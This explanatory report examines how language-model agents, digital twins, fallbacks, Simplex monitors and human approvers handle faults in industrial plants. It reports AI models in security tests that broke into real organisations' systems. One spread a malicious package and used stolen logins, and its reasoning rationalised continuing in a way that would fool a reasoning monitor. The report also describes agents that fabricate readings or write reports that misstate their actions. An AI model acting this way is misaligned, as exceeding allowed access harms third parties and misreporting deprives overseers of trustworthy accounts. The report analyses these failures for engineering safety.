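For the mixing plant, Vyas and colleagues report 60 successes in 60 runs with GPT-4.1-mini and 51 in 60 with GPT-4o-mini. The five faults account for only 50 runs per model, so the totals appear to include the ten fault-free trials also run with each model. Without those trials, the scores are 50 out of 50 and 41 out of 50. Both models are small and newer ones have replaced them, so the rates matter less than how the weaker model failed.

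With the degraded pump, the action agent caused the errors. It never left out a device that the plan needed, but it switched on the central pump, which the plan was meant to spare. Of its 184 activations in this scenario, 71 were not part of the plan. Vyas and colleagues explain that the action agent had reconsidered the fault after the planner dealt with it. They recommend restricting the agent to the devices that the chosen state permits. Since the knowledge graph already lists those devices for every state, a few lines of code could return the list, which would prevent all 71 extra activations.

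In the sensor-fault scenario, only 64.6% of the planner's plans were correct. It often sent the liquid through the bypass when the normal route was still usable. The action agent turned every plan, right or wrong, into exactly the commands the plan required, and so scored 100% for correctness. An engineer who checked only this agent, the last one before the equipment, would have found nothing wrong.

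Some of these runs succeeded after reprompting. Judging from the published percentages, nine runs with the degraded pump needed a correction and four of them then succeeded, while six runs with the sensor fault needed one and two of them succeeded. By the same estimate, 45 of all 60 runs needed a correction and 36 of those succeeded. Without corrections, GPT-4o-mini would therefore have succeeded in about 15 of the 60 runs.

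GPT-4.1-mini needed no corrections in the mixing plant, so the twin had no bad plans to reject. The perfect score is therefore evidence about the model and its grounding, but hardly any evidence about the twin. For any one fault, ten successes in ten runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%.

### Setpoints that the reactor cannot reach

The reactor is a better test of simulation. Two chemicals react in a stirred vessel, and cooling water in a surrounding jacket removes the heat. Three ordinary controllers control the temperature, liquid level and inlet flow. When a fault occurs, the action agent proposes new setpoints for all three, and any value within the permitted range is valid.

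When deposits foul the cooling surface, for example, the temperature controller opens the cooling valve fully, but the reactor keeps heating up. Requesting a lower temperature then has no effect. Reducing the inlet flow helps because less reaction releases less heat, though the plant then makes less product. Unlike a check of the proposed values against their limits, a simulation of the heat balance can show which change would help.

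Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a success only if one of the model's proposals passed the simulation within five corrections. A run that needed a fixed fallback rule counted as a failure, even if the reactor kept running. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23 of 30.

Most of the difference came from the cooling valve stuck near its closed position. GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two corrections, and every run that needed them succeeded. These runs are the study's best evidence that a twin can reject a plausible plan and lead to a better one. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only four of ten runs, and corrections rescued none of the other six. With the fouled surface, GPT-4o-mini's 50% rescue rate is consistent with one rescue in two runs. The paper's 43% for GPT-4.1-mini does not match its run counts, because two failures cannot be 57% of any whole number of runs.

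### Half a minute on a moving plant

In the mixing plant, a run took 33 seconds on average with GPT-4.1-mini and 41 with GPT-4o-mini. In the reactor, it took 52 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 43 with GPT-4o-mini. Each model call took only two or three seconds. Database queries, simulation, checks and repeated attempts took most of the rest.

Delays this long make a simulation less reliable, because its result holds only for the state it started from. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) reports this effect in an earlier experiment, in which a language model had to hold the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters while a fan blew on one of them. Decisions took an average of 34 seconds on the real heaters and 12 seconds on a digital twin. The researchers attribute the difference to the real heaters running on the last command while the model revised the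 next one. The new readings then no longer matched the predicted state, which led to more corrections and therefore more delay.

On the digital twin, the simulated heaters were paused for 30 seconds while the language model worked, so their state didn't change before the plan was ready. A real reactor can't be paused like this. A more realistic remedy would be to predict the plant's state at the time the plan will be ready, start the simulation from that state, and check the actual state again just before the first command. The language model had little to offer for this job anyway, because on the real heaters the average error with GPT-3.5 was 35% larger than with an ordinary controller.

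### When another attempt helps

Reprompting works well against one-off mistakes. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of producing an acceptable plan, a first try and five corrections will all fail only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). GPT-4o-mini's attempts were evidently not independent, because it failed in six of its ten runs with the stuck cooling valve, mostly by using up all its corrections.

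A rejection usually describes a symptom, such as a temperature above its limit. A model that has correctly identified the fault can use that information to adjust its numbers, but if it has failed to identify that extra cooling is unavailable, it may request more cooling and receive much the same rejection. Vyas and colleagues similarly conclude that corrections cannot make up for a model's failure to connect the fault with a particular part of the plant, and that such a model may keep proposing plausible actions that do not apply.

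The 2025 study contains a cleaner demonstration. Vyas and Mercangöz generated 20 random state machines at each of ten sizes and asked models for a path from a faulty state to normal operation. Code checked each path and reported any transition that did not exist. On the largest machines, with 25 states and 300 transitions, GPT-4o found a valid path in 16 of 20 cases at the first attempt and in all 20 with up to five corrections. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, went from 5 to 6. The prompts told the models to avoid paths they had already tried, yet most of the corrections produced one of those paths again. (A plant would not need a language model for this task, since a standard search algorithm finds the shortest path every time.)

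Better feedback should help somewhat. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) advise that a rejection should name the limit the plan broke, the size of the violation and the device involved. They say this leads to an acceptable plan much faster than a bare refusal, but they give no measurements. They also suggest limiting corrections by the kind of failure as well as by number. Under such a rule, the system would stop a model that failed twice for the same reason, saving the half-minute that three more failed attempts would have taken.

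The form in which the plant is described to the model also matters. In the first version of the mixing experiment in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) simulated a clogged pipe that the agent had to overcome by raising the pump's power. With a plain-text description of the plant, GPT-4o took all 15 expected actions correctly and needed one correction. With the plant's simulation code, which is a more exact description, it took 12 correctly, missed three pump actions and needed six corrections. These figures come from very few runs.

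That first version had a more serious weakness. Its published pseudocode sends the current action to the plant even after the last correction fails, although the paper's text describes a safety system that takes over at that point with a shutdown or a handover to a person. The plant was a simulation, but on real equipment this would mean executing the plan that the twin had just rejected. The reactor in the 2026 study uses a fixed fallback rule instead.

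### A twin compared with other checks

None of these experiments shows whether simulation is better than a check that takes less computation. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, November 2026) reports a comparison on a larger simulated plant, which makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms, standby pumps and eleven automatic safety functions that the agents cannot override. Twenty scenarios contain one to three faults each, and the plant stops in 18 of them if no agent intervenes.

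An agent may start a standby pump, change a setpoint or reduce production, among other actions. Code first confirms that each command exists and that its values are in range. After that the researchers tried five arrangements:

- No further check.
- A judge: a second call to the same language model reviews the plan.
- A twin: the plan runs for 30 simulated minutes, and the system compares the outcome with that of doing nothing.
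- Written rules: code checks a structured record of the evidence, the hazard, the procedure and the agent's authority, without predicting what the action will do.
- Written rules followed by a 30-minute simulation.

Doing nothing is a useful standard of comparison, because after a fault every option may be bad. If no plan restores normal operation, the twin arrangement picks the least harmful one, applies it only if it improves on doing nothing, and schedules another decision ten minutes later. The combined arrangement works differently. For each important measurement, it calculates how much of the normal safety margin remains:

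margin = (limit − value) / (limit − normal value)

The pressure in the distillation column is normally 1.0 bar, and the plant stops at 1.35 bar. The margin is the fraction of this 0.35 bar range that remains before the plant stops. Suppose the pressure would peak at 1.14 bar if nobody acted, which leaves a margin of 0.6, and at 1.25 bar under the proposed plan, which leaves 0.29. The rule rejects any plan whose smallest margin is more than 0.2 below that of doing nothing, so it rejects this plan even though the pressure would stay below 1.35 bar.

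With GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, the arrangements with a check ended in 5 to 8 stops out of 20, so the choice of check made only a modest difference. In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, the researchers found no single action that would have saved the plant, which suggests that 5 stops is close to the best possible result. The differences were larger with Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest model, which had 13 stops with no check, 7 with written rules and 15 with a language model as judge.

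The two extra stops under the judge could be chance, or they could have occurred because a weak judge rejects useful actions and leaves the plant with no help. In either case, a weak model's opinion of its own plan is a poor substitute for a calculation. One reason appears in the heater study, where Vyas and Mercangöz compared a model's own temperature forecasts with the heat equations. The forecast was 0.1 degrees too high after three seconds and 3.3 degrees too high after thirty. In some calculations the model had ignored heat losses, and in others it had covered the whole period in one step.

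OperAItor pauses simulated time while the agents decide, and its twin is an exact copy of the plant, including the true fault. No real plant would have either advantage, so a real twin will contribute less than the one in these results.

### What the twin cannot test

Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a twin can test a plan only against faults that somebody has already modelled. Engineers can write fixed responses to the faults they foresee, so the case for using a language model rests largely on unforeseen faults, which the twin cannot simulate. If a valve fails in a way that nobody put into the simulation, the twin will run the recovery plan on a plant whose valve works or has a more familiar fault, and may approve a plan that makes matters worse.

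Unusual events are also harder for the planner. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a University of Stuttgart dissertation, reports 100 test cases from a laboratory production line. GPT-4o issued the right command in every routine case but in only 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors. In one test case, a conveyor would not move forward. The correct response was to alert a supervisor, but the generated command ran the conveyor backwards to clear a possible jam. After further training on examples from the line, GPT-4o got all 100 cases right, but such examples do not exist for faults that nobody has foreseen.

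Even a good model of the plant goes out of date as valves slow down, heat exchangers foul, and crews replace pumps with ones that have different performance curves. Xia lists dependence on an accurate digital representation among the main limits of the approach, and notes that all the systems in the dissertation ran in laboratories, simulations or prototypes. In the acetone plant, where the pressure limit is 1.35 bar, a plan passes the check if the twin predicts a peak of 1.30 bar. If the real condenser is slightly dirtier than the simulated one, the pressure may exceed the limit and stop the plant.

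One defence is to run the plan several times in simulation with different plausible values for whatever is uncertain, such as the condition of the condenser, and approve it only if every run stays within the limits. This takes longer and rejects more sound plans. For slow plans, Vyas and colleagues also recommend comparing live readings with the predicted ones while the plan is under way. If the twin forecast 1.10 bar after five minutes and the gauge reads 1.18, the forecast for the next 25 minutes is probably wrong too, and there may still be time to stop. This comparison doesn't help with a command that takes effect at once, such as opening a drain.

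A wrong diagnosis is harder to detect because it can reach both the planner and the twin. In the mixing plant and reactor experiments, the monitoring step names the fault, the planner plans for it, and the twin simulates the plan with that fault present. If monitoring reports a stuck cooling valve when the real problem is a faulty thermometer, the planner will write a sensible plan for a stuck valve, and the simulation will confirm that it works for that fault. Both experiments assumed a correct diagnosis, so they did not test this common-cause error. In OperAItor, the agents can misdiagnose the fault, but the twin copies the true fault from the simulated plant, so it can reject a plan based on the wrong one. In a real plant, the true fault isn't known in advance, so the twin would most likely rely on the same diagnosis as the planner.

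In the swapped-pump case, a digital twin that took the fault from the planner's order would simulate a worn pump 4 and a healthy pump 3, so it would approve isolating the wrong pump.

An independent test would first check whether the diagnosis explains past sensor readings. Code could run the twin with the supposed fault over the last hour and compare the result with the recorded readings. If a simulated stuck valve doesn't reproduce the recorded temperatures, there is reason to doubt the diagnosis before anyone plans around it. The comparison has to use the original sensor data, because data that the planner has relabelled would contain the planner's mistake.

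### When a trial reaches the real system

A test on a twin must also keep its commands from reaching the plant. Agents usually send the same commands to both, and in the prototype by Gill and colleagues, the program reads the proposed actions from one shared configuration file and applies them first to the twin and then to the plant. This is harmless when the plant is itself a simulation, but on a real site, a wrong network address could send test commands to the plant's equipment.

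Something similar has happened in computer security. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. It had disclosed three of them in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

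Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic at first took such statements more or less at face value, but now considers the reasoning biased towards a conclusion that let the model continue its task. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised its target as a real company and attacked it anyway, because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. A monitoring program that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning persuaded the program too.

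These models were told to attack something, and a maintenance planner is not, so the incidents don't show how often a planner would confuse a digital twin with a real plant. They do show that neither a sentence in the prompt nor a model's own belief about where it is working can serve as a barrier. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been isolated from the internet as intended, but adds that models should also behave well when isolation fails.

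For a plant, isolation means that the computer running the twin has no network route to the controllers and no password they accept, so a trial command sent to the wrong address fails with an error. Only the gate should hold the credentials for the live equipment, and it should accept a plan only with a record of the simulation that approved it. The opposite mistake also needs a check. If an approved command goes to the twin by accident, the simulated valve closes and the planner reports success, but the real valve stays open. A reading from the physical valve's position sensor would reveal this, provided that the twin cannot supply that reading.

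## What should happen when no acceptable plan is found or a step fails midway?

A faulty plant keeps running while a simulator rejects one plan after another. A plan that passes can still fail halfway and leave the equipment in a state that nobody planned for. The fallback is what the system does next in either case. Ordinary software usually tries again, which is harmless when a web page fails to load, but retrying is riskier on equipment because a command that appears to have failed may already have moved something.

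### A pump isolated halfway

Suppose pump 4 is carrying the load and an isolation agent has to make pump 3 safe for a technician. The agent stops pump 3, opens its breaker and closes its suction valve. Next it must close the discharge valve and open a drain to release the pressure in the casing. It sends the command to close the discharge valve and gets no reply. There are three possible reasons:

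- the valve closed, but the reply got lost;
- the valve began to close and jammed on grit;
- the command never arrived, and the valve is still open.

Sending "close" again is harmless in the first and third cases, but in the second it may drive the motor against the obstruction and bend the valve stem. The wording of the command also matters. "Close" is usually idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, but "turn a quarter turn" is not.

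Carrying on is riskier than retrying. If the agent opens the drain while the discharge valve is partly open, water from the pressurised pipe can flow back through the pump and onto the floor, unless a check valve stops it. Undoing the earlier steps, as a database does when a transaction fails, could be worse. The agent would reopen the suction valve and close the breaker. By then, a technician who saw the pump stop may have started to loosen the casing, and a padlock would protect them only if it were already on.

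*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes a lost reply in software, in which a payment succeeds, the confirmation disappears, and a retry pays twice. The common remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label on each request that lets the receiving system ignore a second copy. A key would make it safe to retry after the lost reply from pump 3, but it would not help with the jammed valve, because the controller would treat the request as handled and ignore the retry while the valve was still half open.

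Models do not always use these keys correctly. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and a spare one after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the spare was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key". Further rewordings produced a similar gap, 113 of 120 against 27 of 120. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly all 40 times. The tasks were synthetic software jobs, but there is little reason to let a model choose the key in a plant, since fixed code can attach it.

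*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicated actions by agents, includes written rules that would suit equipment well. Before repeating an action, the agent must check whether the first attempt took effect, allowing for any known delay before the result shows. It must never repeat an irreversible action without that confirmation, and if it can't get confirmation, it must tell a person. Planners often broke written motor limits at the synchrotron, so a gate should enforce such rules. For pump 3, the gate would block any further valve command until it had a reading from the valve's position sensor.

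### What each fallback needs

| Fallback | What it needs | When it is a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded retry | An action that is safe to repeat, a reading of the result, a limit on attempts | The step is irreversible or its result is unknown |
| New plan from the observed state | Fresh readings of everything the job has touched, and time to plan | Readings are missing, or the plant changes faster than the planner can respond |
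| Simpler fixed controller | A state from which that controller can recover | The equipment it relies on is broken or isolated |
| Holding the present state | Equipment that is stable as it stands | Heat, pressure or liquid level keeps rising |
| Controlled shutdown | A tested sequence, and the power and working valves to complete it | Stopping removes cooling, ventilation or support for a load |
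| Handover to staff | A qualified person, an accurate account of what has happened, and time to act | Nobody can understand the situation and respond in time |

Holding is a good start for the half-isolated pump, because pump 4 is running, pump 3 is stopped with its breaker open, and nothing is building up. The system should keep the drain shut, warn the technician not to touch pump 3, and send someone to look at the valve. Any new plan must start from what that person finds, not from the old plan's list of completed steps. That list may contain errors, since agents sometimes fabricate a missing reading after a tool fails.

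If a reaction produces heat, holding the reactor in its current state would be dangerous. Switching everything off could also be dangerous, because the reaction may continue after the feed stops and still need the cooling pump. A mine needs its ventilation fans while people are underground, and a robot arm that loses power needs brakes to avoid dropping its load. Each machine therefore needs its own defined safe state.

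The safe response to a failure can change during a job. Restarting pump 3 might be a reasonable response to trouble with pump 4 before anyone opens pump 3, but once the casing is open, restarting it could kill someone. Engineers can attach a fallback to each step before the plan runs. For example, the fallback could be to hold if the discharge valve fails to close, and to keep both valves shut and call the crew if the drain jams open.

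### Choosing a remedy by the type of failure

In June 2026, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, described software that chooses the remedy automatically. "Self-healing" here means applying listed remedies to listed types of failure, of which there are eight:

1. A tool times out or is unavailable: wait and retry, use an equivalent tool, or plan around it.
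2. A call has invalid arguments: repair the call.
3. The output is malformed or incomplete: request it again or use another tool.
4. The agent chose the wrong tool: replan that step.
5. The information is old or insufficient: fetch it again or try another source.
6. Two sources disagree: check an independent one.
7. A verifier rejects the result: gather evidence and redo the work.
8. The agent is repeating itself without progress: end the loop, then replan from a stable point or hand over.

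The software tries small repairs before it replaces the whole plan. A recovery budget limits the number of retries, new plans, substitute tools and calls to stronger models, as well as the total time and cost. Failed attempts count against the budget. A verifier checks the state after each repair. When the budget runs out, the software returns a partial result if that is safe, and otherwise stops or passes the task to someone else.

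Suresh Babu and Agrawal tested this on 100 synthetic office tasks, such as looking up orders and estimating shipping costs, with deliberately introduced tool faults. A fixed program stood in for the language model. Over 1,800 runs of each method, choosing a remedy by type of failure completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for retrying and 93.8% for replanning everything. A separate test gave each method the same number of recovery attempts:

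| Method | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry only | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| Replan everything | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Remedy chosen by failure type | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

The choice of remedy matters most when an agent gets only one attempt and hardly matters when it gets five. An agent controlling a valve is closer to the first case. Removing the part of the method that classifies failures lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the gain does come from matching the remedy to the failure. In runs with a fault, the method did worst on the two faults most like a lost connection to a machine, completing 79.3% of runs after timeouts and 75.3% when a tool was unavailable.

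The verifier made no difference when tools returned visible errors. When they returned plausible wrong values, 17.6% of completed runs without the verifier ended in an undetected wrong answer, compared with none of those with it. This is weak evidence of how well a verifier would work in a plant, because this one used the benchmark's own criteria for a correct answer. In a smaller test with a live language model, all three methods completed all 30 of their runs, so the test could not show which was best.

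The first remedy for a timeout is to retry, which is fine for looking up an order but wrong for operating the discharge valve. Suresh Babu and Agrawal themselves recommend more cautious recovery for tools with irreversible effects. A plant could split the timeout class in two and automatically retry only readings, as the mirror-coating software does. Recovery would also have to end with something other than returning a partial result, since an isolation that is three-fifths complete has no useful one to return.

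### Failures that no planner could prevent

A planner can use up its whole recovery budget on a step that is physically impossible. In *Alpha* (October 2026), Joy tried to separate such cases from planning errors by giving two planners the same faults. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a red block and put it in a marked zone. Llama-3 planned the movements in 75 episodes, and a conventional script planned them in 75 matching episodes. Each pair of episodes used the same random seed, so if the block slipped from the gripper under one planner, it also slipped under the other.

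| Condition | Script succeeded | Llama-3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delayed sensor data | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Slipping grip | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Target shifted out of reach | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Delayed data and slipping grip | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Corrupted plan text | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Excluding the last row, Llama-3 and the script each succeeded in 33 of 60 episodes and failed in the same 27. Without the script for comparison, someone might have attributed all 27 failures to Llama-3. The last row does not compare the planners fairly, because the script never writes its plan as text and so had no text that could be corrupted. A format check rejected Llama-3's damaged plans and the arm stayed still, which is a safe fallback for an arm at rest.

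Joy's experiment is too easy to support its conclusion that the language model showed no reasoning deficit under physical faults. Every correct plan consists of the same few movements, and the planner finished its work before the block slipped, so it never had to respond to the fault. The sensor delay was also milder than intended because the simulator had stored only half a second of history, and the resulting error of 2.5 cm was within the gripper's tolerance. The planners also differed when the target was out of reach. Llama-3 caused safety incidents at all three offsets, while the script caused them only at the largest.

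The method is still useful for choosing a fallback. After a step fails, the system could test a conventional controller on the same step, with the same fault, in a digital twin. If that controller also fails, another plan from the language model is unlikely to help, and the system can hold, shut down or call staff. If the controller succeeds in the twin, it can probably finish the real step itself.

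### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture is a standard control-engineering design for switching from an unproven controller to a trusted one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller with a verified design, and a monitor that switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft ground-collision avoidance system whose backup controller performs a fixed roll and pull-up.

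The monitor must act before the system reaches its limit. *Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes the safe region, which contains every acceptable state, from a smaller recovery region inside it, where the simple controller can keep the system safe. A reactor at 89 °C with a limit of 90 °C is in the safe region, but if it is heating quickly, even full cooling may not keep it below 90 °C.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, state the switching condition precisely. Let x be the present state, u the command that the unproven controller proposes, and η (eta) the time until the next decision. U is the set of unsafe states and R the set of recoverable ones. The monitor switches to the simple controller if:

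Reach≤η(x, u) ∩ U ≠ ∅  or  Reach=η(x, u) ⊄ R

The first part means that the command could lead to an unsafe state before the next decision. The second means that, at the next decision, the system could be in a state from which the simple controller cannot recover. If neither is true, the command may run, because the system can still switch to the simple controller at the next decision. A system that starts in R and follows this rule stays safe as long as the model used to predict its behaviour is correct.

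Calculating every reachable state can be slow. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut, which shrinks the recovery region by a margin:

margin = fastest possible rate of change × time between decisions

In an invented example, a reactor has a limit of 90 °C. After the simple controller fully opens the cooling valve, the temperature can rise another 6 degrees before it falls, so the recovery region ends at 84 °C. If the reactor can heat by 0.1 degrees a second, a monitor that checks every second must switch to the simple controller at 83.9 °C, and one that checks every 30 seconds must switch at 81 °C. A monitor that checks every two minutes, about as long as the slowest query took in the Eramet system, must switch at 72 °C, so the planner would never control a reactor that normally runs at 75 °C.

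A separate, fast monitor can let the planner work up to 83.9 °C, but it doesn't make up for slow planning. If the temperature starts to rise from 80 °C, the monitor will take over after about 40 seconds, before a planner that needs two minutes to respond can correct the rise. Such takeovers will be frequent if the planner is slow. Slow monitoring uses up safety margin, and this includes checking commands with a digital twin that needs half a minute to evaluate each one.

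Damare and colleagues use a less cautious calculation that takes the proposed command into account. It uses a barrier certificate, a function h(x) that is positive in states the simple controller can provably keep safe. The monitor forecasts h one period ahead, subtracts the largest possible forecasting error, and switches to that controller if the result is zero or less. A short period matters here too, because with a second-degree approximation, doubling the period multiplies the error bound by eight. On a simulated local power grid, the method kept the voltage safe even when the researchers attacked the neural network controlling it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that do more of the checking during operation and use a stored safe sequence of commands if a check runs out of time.

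The system also needs a rule for when to return control to the planner. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to settle under the simple controller before switching back, because rapid switching can destabilise a system even if each controller is stable by itself. Damare and colleagues wait until the safety margin would last several periods at its current rate of change.

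*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the last layer of protection around language models and similar systems. It is a research agenda and reports no trial with a planner. Simplex is better suited to quantities that engineers have equations for, such as temperature and voltage, than to maintenance jobs. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original version protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the computer running the monitor fails, nothing triggers the switch to the simple controller, which is a good reason to put the monitor and the simple controller on separate hardware.

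A monitor that tracks only temperature and flow would also miss the swapped pumps, because both values stay normal until worn pump 3 seizes. By then, the simple controller can't start pump 4 because it is isolated. For maintenance work, the monitor's definition of a recoverable state must therefore include the availability and condition of standby equipment.

### Whether staff can take over

When the automatic options run out, most designs, including the one in the process-plant experiments, shut the process down or call a person. Calling a person works only if someone on site still knows how to run the process.

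In 2026 the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, asked 696 practitioners about an extreme case: whether their critical processes could continue safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control. Only 15% said they could, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know, according to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026). *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) reports that the OT Cyber Coalition cites the 15% figure in its November 2026 policy report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*.

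Senior security executives were more optimistic in a separate SANS survey. All who answered expected production to continue if the company's office computers were fully compromised, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. However, the two groups answered different questions, and SANS does not give the number of executives. Of the practitioners, 27% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, while 25% expected to need two to seven days, longer than most could confidently run it by hand. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, notes that these recovery times are estimates, not measurements, and that seven vendors sponsored the research, several of which sell monitoring tools for industrial networks.

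Losing a planner is a milder problem than losing central control, because the operators' screens and the PLCs should still work, so the 15% probably understates how many plants could manage without a planner. But the survey measured how long plants could cope, while a half-finished isolation needs a quick and correct response. An operator may have only minutes to work out which valves have moved, which commands got no reply and whether anyone is near the pump. The system has to provide this information from sensor readings, because the planner's own summary may contain the original mistake.

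Knowledge of this kind is often concentrated in a few people. In the survey, 68% said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. Executives reported that drills required IT security staff in 83% of cases, but plant managers and frontline operators in only 58%. SANS recommends testing plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*). A plant with a planner could also run a drill in which staff stop the planner partway through isolating a pump that nobody is working on, then time how long the crew takes to establish the position of every valve and finish the job.

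## Does approval by a person catch the errors that are left?

A command for the wrong pump can pass the gate, the simulation and the interlocks, so many designs ask a person to approve it before it runs. "Human in the loop" covers at least four arrangements, which make different demands on that person:

| Arrangement | Information the person needs | Time it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
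| Approving each action | The exact command, the state of the equipment and the steps that led here | Under a minute each, many times a day | A harmless-looking step can complete a harmful sequence |
| Approving a whole plan | Every step in order, the evidence for the diagnosis and the predicted result | Several minutes, once | The plant can change after the approval |
| Approving only actions above a risk level | The same as for each action | Under a minute each, less often | Nobody sees an action that the ranking wrongly treats as safe |
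| Watching and intervening | Live readings, and a stop control that works in the middle of a step | Constant attention | Attention drifts, and some actions finish before anyone can react |

Ranking actions by risk is partly a matter of opinion. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers who sorted 125 computer commands into safe, needing approval and forbidden. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Watching an agent has a different problem, because people may not know when to check. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, interviewed eight people who had supervised office and web agents, and six said that being able to take over at any time still left them unsure when to check.

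### Errors that look right

People look closely at a result when something has visibly gone wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do the same when nothing looks wrong. The 36 participants, who had at least basic programming skills, each used a coding agent on six tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied tests, and in two it had a defect that the tests did not detect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

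Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on the ones they got right. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no difference. If the same holds in a plant, knowing the equipment will help an approver more than knowing the planner.

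A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed test, and 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between.

The request to isolate pump 4 is an error of the silent kind, because no test has failed.

### What the request has to show

Many approvers see only the planner's account of its work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' accounts of their work with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. An agent's final report mentioned about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to match the plan rather than its actions.

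An agent's account can also be false. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant accepted a food order because the agent's log listed three added items, although the shopping cart on the screen held two. In the pump case, an approver who reads only the planner's summary gets the wrong tag from the same source as the three sub-agents, so the approval is one more check with a common-cause error. To notice the swap, the approver would need to see each pump's vibration trend, taken directly from that pump's sensor, beside the tag of the pump to be isolated.

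Better information helps reviewers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or refused requests from an office agent. In a typical unsafe case, the user has said that an auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and only the earlier step reveals the problem. Similarly, closing a cooling valve is harmless unless an earlier step has already shut the other coolant route.

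Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

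Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of rearranging them is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fullest displays.

Half the requests in this experiment were unsafe, whereas nearly all requests in a plant would be safe. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and the rates for the best display still held, the approver would stop seven or eight of the unsafe requests and refuse about 140 of the 990 safe ones. That is about 18 safe requests refused for each unsafe one stopped. Real staff would soon stop refusing so many, and would probably also let more unsafe requests through.

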